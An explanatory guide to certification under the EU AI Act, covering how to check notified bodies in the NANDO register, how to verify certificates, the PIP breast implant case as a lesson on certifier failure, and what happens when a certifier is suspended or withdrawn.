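According to recital 2 of the amendment, the national frameworks for conformity assessment were still behind schedule in July 2026, almost a year after the rules on designating notified bodies began to apply. A certifier cannot apply for designation until there is an authority to apply to, and that authority needs AI experts to assess the application properly.

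Lawmakers responded by postponing the high-risk rules, reducing duplicate paperwork and letting existing product certifiers work while they apply for designation. These measures help mainly with products. They give authorities and certifiers more time, but they don't include training in how to test a model. Letting certifiers work before designation could also hide a shortage of qualified ones, because the total would include certifiers whose AI expertise nobody has examined closely.

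The problem is more immediate for biometrics, because its rules apply first and the interim power covers only Section A products. Every private certifier of face recognition therefore needs an AI Act designation before it can start certifying.

The business case is uncertain too. The Porto laboratory would have to pay for accreditation, insurance and specialist staff before earning anything. Once the standards are complete, its potential clients may switch to internal control. Demand could therefore peak in 2027, when few certifiers are ready, and fall soon after they have invested. Some companies would still want an outside certificate to reassure customers, but the laboratory can't rely on that demand.

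Annex XIV has no codes for the other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so no certifier can become a notified body for them and show that it is ready. The Commission must take notified bodies' capacity into account before requiring outside assessment of these uses, but that capacity cannot develop under the present codes. The Commission could add the codes early to see who applies, although few certifiers would pay for a designation to do work that the law does not yet require.

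## Using NANDO to check who can certify a system

NANDO (New Approach Notified and Designated Organisations), the Commission's free online register, is the place to check what a certifier may legally certify, because the certifier's own website is a poor guide. According to ÚNMZ, the Czech standards and testing office, the Commission has merged NANDO with a database on noise emissions in a portal called the Single Market Compliance Space.

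National authorities supply the information and the Commission publishes it. Arboportaal's *NANDO information system*, a page on a Dutch government site, explains that member states are responsible for both notifying bodies and withdrawing them. If the Porto laboratory's entry lacks a code it should have, the Portuguese authority has to correct it.

### Notification and publication

Article 30 of the AI Act covers notification. The Blue Guide defines this as a notifying authority informing the Commission and the other member states that it has designated a body that meets the legal requirements. Under Article 35, the Commission must give each body an identification number, publish a list of the bodies and their activities, and keep the list up to date.

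A body's right to certify under the AI Act comes from the notification. The body may start work once the objection period has passed without an objection, and the two relevant articles do not also require publication in NANDO. A NANDO entry is therefore strong evidence of a designation but does not create it. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, by contrast, a designation becomes valid the day after it appears in NANDO.

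A laboratory could therefore lawfully certify face recognition for a short time without appearing in the register. A provider who is given this explanation should ask the notifying authority to confirm in writing when it notified the laboratory, for what scope, and that nobody objected. The register may also still list a body that has lost its designation, and the old entry does not authorise that body to certify. On its page *Notified bodies*, the European Commission says only that it "strives to maintain" an up-to-date list.

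### Reading an entry

Suppose Portugal has notified the Porto laboratory. This invented entry contains the information a provider needs to look for:

| Field | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | The laboratory's registered company name, Porto | The same company will sign the contract and the certificate |
| Number | 9999 | It matches the number on the certificate and beside the CE marking |
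| Law | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | The entry is for the AI Act and not only for a product law |
| Procedure | Annex VII | The body may carry out the procedure the provider has to follow |
| Codes | AIB 0201, AIH 0204 | They cover both the use and the technology |
| Restrictions | Faces only | The system stays within them |
| Status and dates | Active since 19 May 2027, no expiry date | The designation is in force now and was in force when the body signed the certificate |

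The codes need the most careful checking because one matching code is not enough. According to recital 43 of the 2026 amendment, the combination of codes is meant to ensure that a body is fully competent for the systems it assesses.

Restrictions can be very specific. In February 2026, the Dutch infrastructure ministry designated Kiwa Nederland B.V. under the EU's law on ships' equipment. The notice, Staatscourant's *Aanwijzing als Notified Body Marine Equipment Directive, Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport* (2026), lists eight numbered items of fire-protection equipment for which the company may carry out Module B. A shipyard that checked only that Kiwa was listed under the right law would miss these limits.

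### The number beside the CE marking

When a notified body has assessed a system under the AI Act, the body's four-digit number comes directly after the CE marking, whether printed or digital. Under Article 48, the body adds the number itself or instructs the provider to do so. The number must also appear in any advertising that mentions that the system meets the requirements for CE marking.

A notified body has only one number, even if member states have notified it under several laws. The number identifies the certifier but not the law under which it worked. A face-recognition camera, for instance, could carry a number because a notified body audited its maker under the radio equipment rules. A buyer could easily assume from the number that someone had checked the face recognition too.

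A product without a notified body's number may still have been examined by one. Many product laws follow the 2008 template and require the number only if the notified body takes part in checking production. If a toy passes a type examination under Module B and its maker then checks production under Module C, the toy normally carries no number, even though a notified body examined the design. Article 48 of the AI Act is worded more broadly, referring to the body "responsible for" the procedures in Article 43. It is unclear which rule prevails for a toy with high-risk AI. The declaration of conformity is more reliable here because it must identify any notified body that took part.

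### How many bodies the register lists for the AI Act

As of early December 2026, no notified body is known to be listed for the AI Act under any code. The evidence is indirect, and one new entry would change the answer, so a provider should check the register before relying on this.

DEKRA, a German testing and certification group, and BSI have come closest. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the Dutch accreditation council, RvA, had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric AI: remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same council for the same three kinds. These kinds correspond to codes AIB 0201 to 0203, which did not yet exist. Neither company mentioned a notification.

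A Dutch notification would also need a Dutch notifying authority. The Dutch government proposed in a draft law that a minister take this role for biometric systems. In a 2026 letter, it still described the organisation of AI supervision as "intended".

In May 2026, Team-NB, which represents certifiers of medical devices, wrote that designation procedures could begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, which might be in early 2027. It complained that almost two years had passed "largely unused".

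The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, has had the same problem. Its provisions on notified bodies began to apply on 11 June 2026, but by 8 September NANDO still listed no notified bodies for it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide.

For the stadium company, which needs a notified certifier by the spring of 2027, a start early that year would be very late. In the meantime the company can do several useful things:

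- It can finish its technical documentation and quality management system, which any notified body will ask for.
- It can ask accredited certifiers when they expect a notification, for which codes, and whether they keep a waiting list.
- It can sign a conditional contract, under which it may leave and recover its fees if the certifier has no designation by an agreed date.
- It can search the whole EU, since notified bodies may work outside their own country.

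A provider should not pay for an "AI Act certificate" from a certifier that is still waiting to be designated. Annex VII requires a notified body, so a certificate signed before the designation takes effect would not meet the requirement. A notified body could still review the test results later and decide whether it needed more.

The company could also start selling before 2 December 2027 and rely on the exemption for systems already on the market, but face-recognition software may soon need a design change that ends the exemption.

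### How a provider should check a certifier

1. Write down the required procedure and codes before opening NANDO. It is easy to talk oneself into a near match after finding a certifier with a free slot.
2. Search by law instead of by company name. For biometric systems the law is the AI Act, and for a lift or a medical device it is the product law first and then the AI Act.
3. Compare every code, procedure and restriction with the list from step 1.
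4. Compare the registered name, address and number with those in the draft contract.
5. Save a dated copy of the entry, and check again before the body issues the certificate. An assessment can take a year, and the scope can change in that time.
6. If anything is unclear, ask the notifying authority. The certifier has an interest in the answer.

### Two lookups

The manufacturer of the tumour detector looks up its usual certifier and finds an entry for the Medical Devices Regulation but none for the AI Act. The certifier may still have the interim power to assess AI in medical devices.

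The interim power depends on what an authority checked during the medical notification. The list of activities that Article 35 requires would not show this, so the manufacturer has to get proof from the certifier. The medical entry has its own codes, which must cover diagnostic software. If the certifier passes all these checks, it can take on the tumour detector but not the stadium software, which the interim power does not cover.

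A certifier's country can matter too. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes a Norwegian company, DNV Product Assurance AS (number 2460). Norway takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, the AI Act was still under scrutiny for incorporation into that agreement in June 2026. A manufacturer that uses a Norwegian certifier should ask the certifier how and when it expects to obtain an AI Act designation.

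The other lookup concerns the Porto laboratory, whose invented entry lists AIB 0201 and AIH 0204. The stadium company has added microphones at the turnstiles so its software can also recognise banned fans by their voices. AIB 0201 still fits, because the system still identifies people remotely. But the entry doesn't cover voice recognition, because AIH 0204 is for images and video, and voices need AIH 0202, the code for signals and audio. The entry also restricts the laboratory to faces.

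The laboratory therefore cannot certify the new version. Subcontracting the audio work to a specialist would not help, because a subcontractor's skills do not widen the laboratory's designation. The company can look for a body with all three codes, wait while the laboratory applies for a wider scope, or sell the version without microphones.

### How a buyer should check a certificate

Now suppose the company offers its software to a football club and shows it a certificate. The club can check it in this order:

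1. Read which law and procedure the certificate names. For the stadium software it should name the AI Act and Annex VII.
2. Look up the certifier's number in NANDO and compare the company name and address.
3. Check that the AI Act entry covers the system's codes, and that the designation was in force on the day the body signed.
4. Compare the product name and version on the certificate with what the seller is offering, and read any conditions.
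5. Find the system in the EU database and compare the certificate with the copy there.
6. Ask the notified body whether the certificate is still valid. NANDO lists certifiers and not the certificates they have issued, so a forger could copy a real body's name and number onto a false document.

An employer buying a CV sorter needs a different check, because recruitment software goes through internal control. The employer should expect a declaration of conformity from the provider and a CE marking without a notified body's number under the AI Act. An "AI Act certificate" from an outside company is voluntary at best and is not the certificate the Act describes, though it may report on careful testing and be worth reading.

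### Documents that look like the legal certificate

Three documents are easy to confuse because a certification company may be involved in all of them:

| Document | Issued by | Issued to | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification company | An organisation that develops or uses AI | The organisation's management system |
| Accreditation certificate | A national accreditation body | A certification company | The certification company's competence for a task |
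| Annex VII certificate | A notified body | The provider | A named AI system's technical documentation |

Marketing adds to the confusion. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* offers "accredited CE certification" for high-risk biometric systems and lists ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations from three accreditation bodies among the reasons to choose BSI. Both statements can be true, but neither the word "accredited" nor three accreditations to audit management systems give BSI the power to issue a certificate under the AI Act.

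DEKRA went further in its March announcement, describing itself as "now authorized" to carry out conformity assessments. The trade news site Biometric Update repeated this in *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, calling DEKRA the first "officially authorized" organisation. Accreditation means only that DEKRA has shown its competence. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the authority to certify comes from notification, since only notified bodies may perform these assessments. The accreditor, RvA, also separates the two steps. Its *ASR006 Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025) contains rules for accreditation "for the purpose of" notification and defines NANDO as the system that makes notified bodies known.

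DEKRA also shows why the exact company matters. On Team-NB's list, DEKRA Certification B.V. in the Netherlands has the number 0344 and DEKRA Certification GmbH in Germany has 0124. They are separate notified bodies, and a designation for one does not extend to the other. The March announcement refers only to "DEKRA", without identifying the company. The accreditor is Dutch, which suggests that the Dutch company holds the accreditation. If only the Dutch company later obtains an AI Act designation, the German company may do some of the work as a subcontractor, under the usual conditions, but the Dutch company must issue the certificate.

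A withdrawn scope is harder to notice. Suppose the Porto laboratory also tests radio equipment as a notified body and then loses its AI Act designation. It would stay in NANDO because of the radio work, so someone who searched for "9999" and stopped at the first result would find nothing wrong. A body can also lose part of its scope under a single law and stay listed, for example if it keeps remote identification but loses emotion recognition. The only way to catch these changes is to open the entry for the right law and recheck the codes and dates.

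### What the register leaves out

Two notified bodies with identical codes look equally qualified in NANDO, even if one has tested fifty face-recognition systems and the other none. The register shows that an authority found each competent enough to designate. It doesn't show how many faulty systems each has caught, how often clients appeal, how long its last assessments took, or its fees and waiting times.

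A provider has to ask the body for these facts, such as the number of comparable systems it has assessed, the qualifications of the people who would do the work, the earliest starting date and the daily rate. References from earlier clients are useful for judging delays but are weak evidence of rigour, since a client that passed easily has little reason to complain.

The register also omits the public authorities that assess biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, because these assessors do this work without a notification. The Dutch draft law therefore excludes such systems from the minister's role as notifying authority. A police force that cannot find its certifier in NANDO should check which public authority its country has made responsible. Providers of systems that the AI Office supervises have to start with the Commission, although the notified body that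 does the testing should appear in the register.

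## When a notified body fails or loses its designation

A certifier can have a valid designation and the right codes in NANDO and still miss a dangerous product. No notified body has yet been in a position to fail under the AI Act, so the best evidence of what may go wrong comes from medical devices, where one certifier overlooked a fraud for years and there were later too few certifiers for the work.

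### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), recounts that TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the design of the implants, after the EU had moved them into the highest risk class. The design file named one medical gel, but a criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using a different one since October 2002.

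France's health products agency discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study, puts the number of women affected at 400,000 worldwide. In France, 18,667 had their implants removed.

Accounts differ on whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had checked PIP's records. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) relies on the facts in a German case, in which TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never inspected business records or had any implants examined. But the French courts found that auditors had checked PIP's orders for raw materials. From 2002, PIP ordered too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made, and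 in 2004 it ordered none.

The French version is worse for the certifier because it means the evidence was in papers its auditors had access to. TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was difficult. PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier, so an auditor would have had to separate the orders, count one type of implant and allow for stock. This objection is fair for a year when PIP ordered little of the relevant gel, but much weaker for a year when it ordered none.

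The auditors also repeatedly found serious departures from the approved procedures for sterilising implants and handling complaints, but they played these down and recommended keeping the certification.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP systematically hid the other gel, and that a notified body's role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. Criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland, but this does not rule out that the certifier was also careless.

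### What the courts made of it

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed in 2012, and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body has to do and whom its work is meant to protect. The EU court's answer in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) partly favoured each side.

Under the medical devices directive of 1993, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it had a "duty to be alert", so if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that the body's involvement was meant to protect the people who end up with the device. The directive had no rule on whether those people could claim compensation from a negligent body, so that depended on national law.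 The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but this requirement did not create such a claim.

National courts then reached different results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland was liable from at least 1 September 2006, by which time the warning signs justified an unannounced visit. The court also found that starting liability only in 2006 was contradictory, because the gel orders had already been inadequate for years, and it sent the case back to an appeal court.

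Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) describes a further ruling in January 2024, almost fourteen years after the fraud came to light. The court awarded 605 of the 1,319 plaintiffs more than €10 million in total, an average of over €16,500 each. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal.

*Schmitt* interprets an old directive, but its reasoning on compensation probably applies to the AI Act, which also requires notified bodies to have insurance without giving anyone a right to sue them. A spectator whom stewards wrongly turn away because of the stadium software would depend on national law for compensation and would have to show that the certifier had neglected its duties.

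The AI Act's inspection rules are weaker than those of the 1993 directive in one respect. The directive expressly allowed unannounced visits, and the Medical Devices Regulation that replaced it requires one at least every five years, but Annex VII of the AI Act provides only for periodic audits. A notified body that wants to make unannounced visits should include them in its contract.

### The same fraud in software

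The stadium company could do what PIP did by getting one model certified and running a cheaper one on its servers. Unlike PIP, it would have no physical material to hide, and an auditor who only read its procedures would not notice the switch.

The substitution is also easier to detect, if someone looks, and the checks don't require much knowledge of neural networks. The notified body can record a digital fingerprint of the certified model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with that of the model in use. Since the company controls its own servers, the body could also send test images through an ordinary customer account and compare the results with those of the certified version. It could also compare the company's release log with the changes the company has reported, which is roughly equivalent to counting gel orders.

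### The shortage of medical device certifiers

The Medical Devices Regulation tightened the rules for devices and made every certifier apply for designation again. It began to apply in May 2021, and certificates under the old directives were to lapse by May 2024 at the latest. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows how far certificates lagged behind applications. The figures are running totals for the association's members, which made up 41 of the 52 designated bodies in 2025:

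| End of year | Applications | Certificates | Certificates as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 | 19% |
| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 25% |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 34% |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 46% |
| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 54% |

*EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027* (Chen, 2026) reports 33,175 applications and 17,549 certificates across all designated bodies by October 2025. The number of bodies has barely grown since. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *20th NB survey* (2026) counts 53, including those that certify only laboratory tests.

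By late 2022, the old deadline was unrealistic. McCarty (2022) reported in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* that more than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire. In March 2023, Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2023/607, which gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for class III and most implantable class IIb devices, and until the end of 2028 for most others. To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024.

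The extension kept devices available, but it let manufacturers continue selling them for years under certificates from a system that lawmakers had replaced because they considered it too weak.

Manufacturers contributed to the delays, as did the shortage of certifiers. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of Commission figures from August 2025, manufacturers held the files for 58% of the time and notified bodies for 42%. The most common reasons for refusing an application were that it was incomplete (39%) and that the notified body was not designated for the product (26%). An AI provider can avoid both problems by completing its file and checking the notified body's designation codes before it applies.

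*Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that notified bodies later reduced their staff as demand for their work fell. A small laboratory that hires AI specialists for a rush in 2027 could likewise find itself with too little work for them afterwards. Team-NB expects bottlenecks under the AI Act too, and the provider of a new AI system has no earlier certificate to rely on while waiting.

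### Certifiers that their clients choose and pay

Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars criticise private certifiers mainly because a strict notified body may lose a client to a more lenient one, while the people harmed by a faulty product have no say in who assesses it.

The PIP case shows how such a relationship can look after a decade. TÜV Rheinland's French sister company carried out most of the audits as a subcontractor. The Cour de cassation described the subcontractor as growing closer to PIP over time, until it managed PIP's dealings with the notified body and set the notified body's fee. According to TÜV Rheinland's appeal, the lower court had also relied on the fact that two auditors handled the finances as well as taking part in audits. The company denied that any of this compromised its independence.

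Refusal rates don't show how common the problem is. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* gives 650 rejections out of 28,489 applications by February 2025, or 2.3%. Manufacturers usually correct faults during the assessment, and many rejections concern paperwork or scope, so careful and careless certifiers could both have low refusal rates.

Defenders of the system cite accreditation, supervision and liability as safeguards. The accreditation body that monitors a certifier is a public authority and does not need the provider's business. But it mostly examines the certifier's competence and procedures, so it may miss the same things as a certifier that examines only a manufacturer's procedures.

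Supervision did not stop the PIP fraud either. According to the same appeal, the German authority responsible for medical certifiers questioned TÜV Rheinland in 2007 about slow handling of incident reports. The fraud continued for almost three more years.

Liability can be expensive enough to deter carelessness. A victims' lawyer quoted by Le Quotidien du Médecin estimated total claims at €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women. This is an advocate's figure. Liability on that scale could also make insurance unaffordable for small laboratories. The deterrent is likely to be weaker for AI, because a rejected face match leaves no medical record and each victim's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

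A more direct remedy is to let someone else choose the certifier, but the AI Act does this mainly for systems that the AI Office supervises.

### How the AI Act's safeguards would have fared

The independence rules in Article 31 ban consultancy, but they do not limit how many years the same auditors may work with one client, or expressly keep auditors out of fee negotiations. Article 31(6) requires documented procedures to protect impartiality, so a notifying authority could insist on both restrictions, and it would be sensible to make them conditions of designation.

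Under Article 33, a notified body must publish a list of its subsidiaries and keep records of a subcontractor's qualifications and work for five years after the arrangement ends. These records would help an investigator. The article's main rule is that subcontractors must meet the same requirements as the body itself. This offers limited reassurance, because the French rules in force during the PIP affair already contained a similar rule.

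Article 37 gives the Commission more power than it has under the general template of 2008. The Commission must investigate, where necessary, if there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence. If the body falls short and its member state does not act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. This power would help when a national authority protects a local certifier. However, it would have done little about PIP until someone raised a doubt, and the Act sets no deadline for the investigation.

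Article 38 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to take part in a coordination group, directly or through representatives. They must also tell one another about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. A provider could try to avoid a recorded refusal by withdrawing its application when the tests go badly. For medical devices, the notified body must report such a withdrawal to the others. The AI Act has no equally explicit rule, although bodies doing similar work must share relevant information about negative results.

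PIP never changed certifier, so exchanges between certifiers would probably not have exposed it. Warnings from regulators might have been more useful. TÜV Rheinland said it had not known that the US regulator had sent PIP a warning letter in 2000 about another type of implant. The coordination group could agree to collect such warnings from outside the EU.

### A suspended certifier, step by step

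Suppose the stadium company holds a certificate from the Porto laboratory. On 1 March 2029, the Portuguese authority suspends the laboratory's designation because most of its face-recognition experts have left. Under Article 36, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the following dates matter:

- **11 March:** The laboratory must have informed the company.
- **1 April:** The certificate stays valid if the authority has confirmed by now that it poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and has set out a timetable for fixing the problem.
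- **1 June:** The company may need a substitute by now. This applies if the authority has instead frozen the laboratory's certificates, so that it can't issue or amend any, and has found it unable to monitor existing ones. The company must then confirm in writing to the authority in its own country that another qualified notified body has temporarily taken over.

Within three months of notifying the suspension, the authority must also report on how it affects certificates. If the authority finds that the laboratory issued some of them unduly, for example without doing the necessary tests, it must require the laboratory to suspend or withdraw them within a reasonable time, and the protection described above does not apply to them.

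Article 36 does not make clear whether the certificate is valid in March, before anyone has confirmed anything. A freeze is also a particular problem for software, because the laboratory cannot issue a supplement to the certificate when an update needs one. The company may then have to keep running an old version with a known weakness.

Now suppose the laboratory cannot replace its experts and the authority withdraws the designation on 1 September 2029. Different rules then apply, and a third set covers a certifier that closes by choice:

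| Event | Conditions for keeping a certificate | Duration | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension or restriction | One of the two confirmations described above | While the suspension lasts and the conditions hold | The same body if it can still monitor, otherwise a temporary substitute |
| Withdrawal | The authority in the provider's country confirms there is no risk, and another notified body accepts immediate responsibility in writing | Nine months, with possible extensions of three months each | The new body, which must finish its assessment within 12 months |
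| Voluntary closure | Another notified body accepts responsibility in writing | Nine months after closure | The new body, which must finish a full assessment within those nine months |

A certifier that plans to close must give at least a year's notice. After a withdrawal the provider has no such warning.

The company's certificate would expire on 1 June 2030, but the new body has until 1 September to finish. An extension can cover the three months in between. Extensions "shall not exceed 12 months in total". This most naturally means that they could last until June 2031, but it could also mean that the certificate must end a year after the withdrawal. The company should plan for the earlier date.

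Even a year may be too short to reassess a system. In the figures summarised by IPN, 60% of medical notified bodies needed 13 to 18 months to assess a quality system and product together, and another 29% needed 19 to 24 months. A second assessment may go faster because the documentation already exists. But no notified body has to take responsibility for a system that a discredited competitor approved, and very few may have the right codes.

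The new body also cannot count on receiving the old one's files. The notifying authority must make sure the files are kept and make them available to other notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities, but Article 36 does not mention the new body. The company should therefore ask for copies of the laboratory's audit and test reports as soon as they exist, and its contract should require the laboratory to help with a transfer.

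If harmonised standards cover all the requirements by then and the company has applied them, it could probably switch to internal control. Otherwise it would have to stop selling when the certificate lapsed. Article 36 does not specify whether football clubs could keep using the software they already have, so the company would need an answer from the market surveillance authority.

The tumour detector has a single certificate, issued under the Medical Devices Regulation, that also covers the AI Act. If the notified body that issued it lost only its AI Act designation, that body could still certify medical devices but might no longer be allowed to monitor the AI. The AI Act has no specific rule for this case. The manufacturer would have to ask both notifying authorities whether a second body could take over the AI part alone or would have to assess the whole device.
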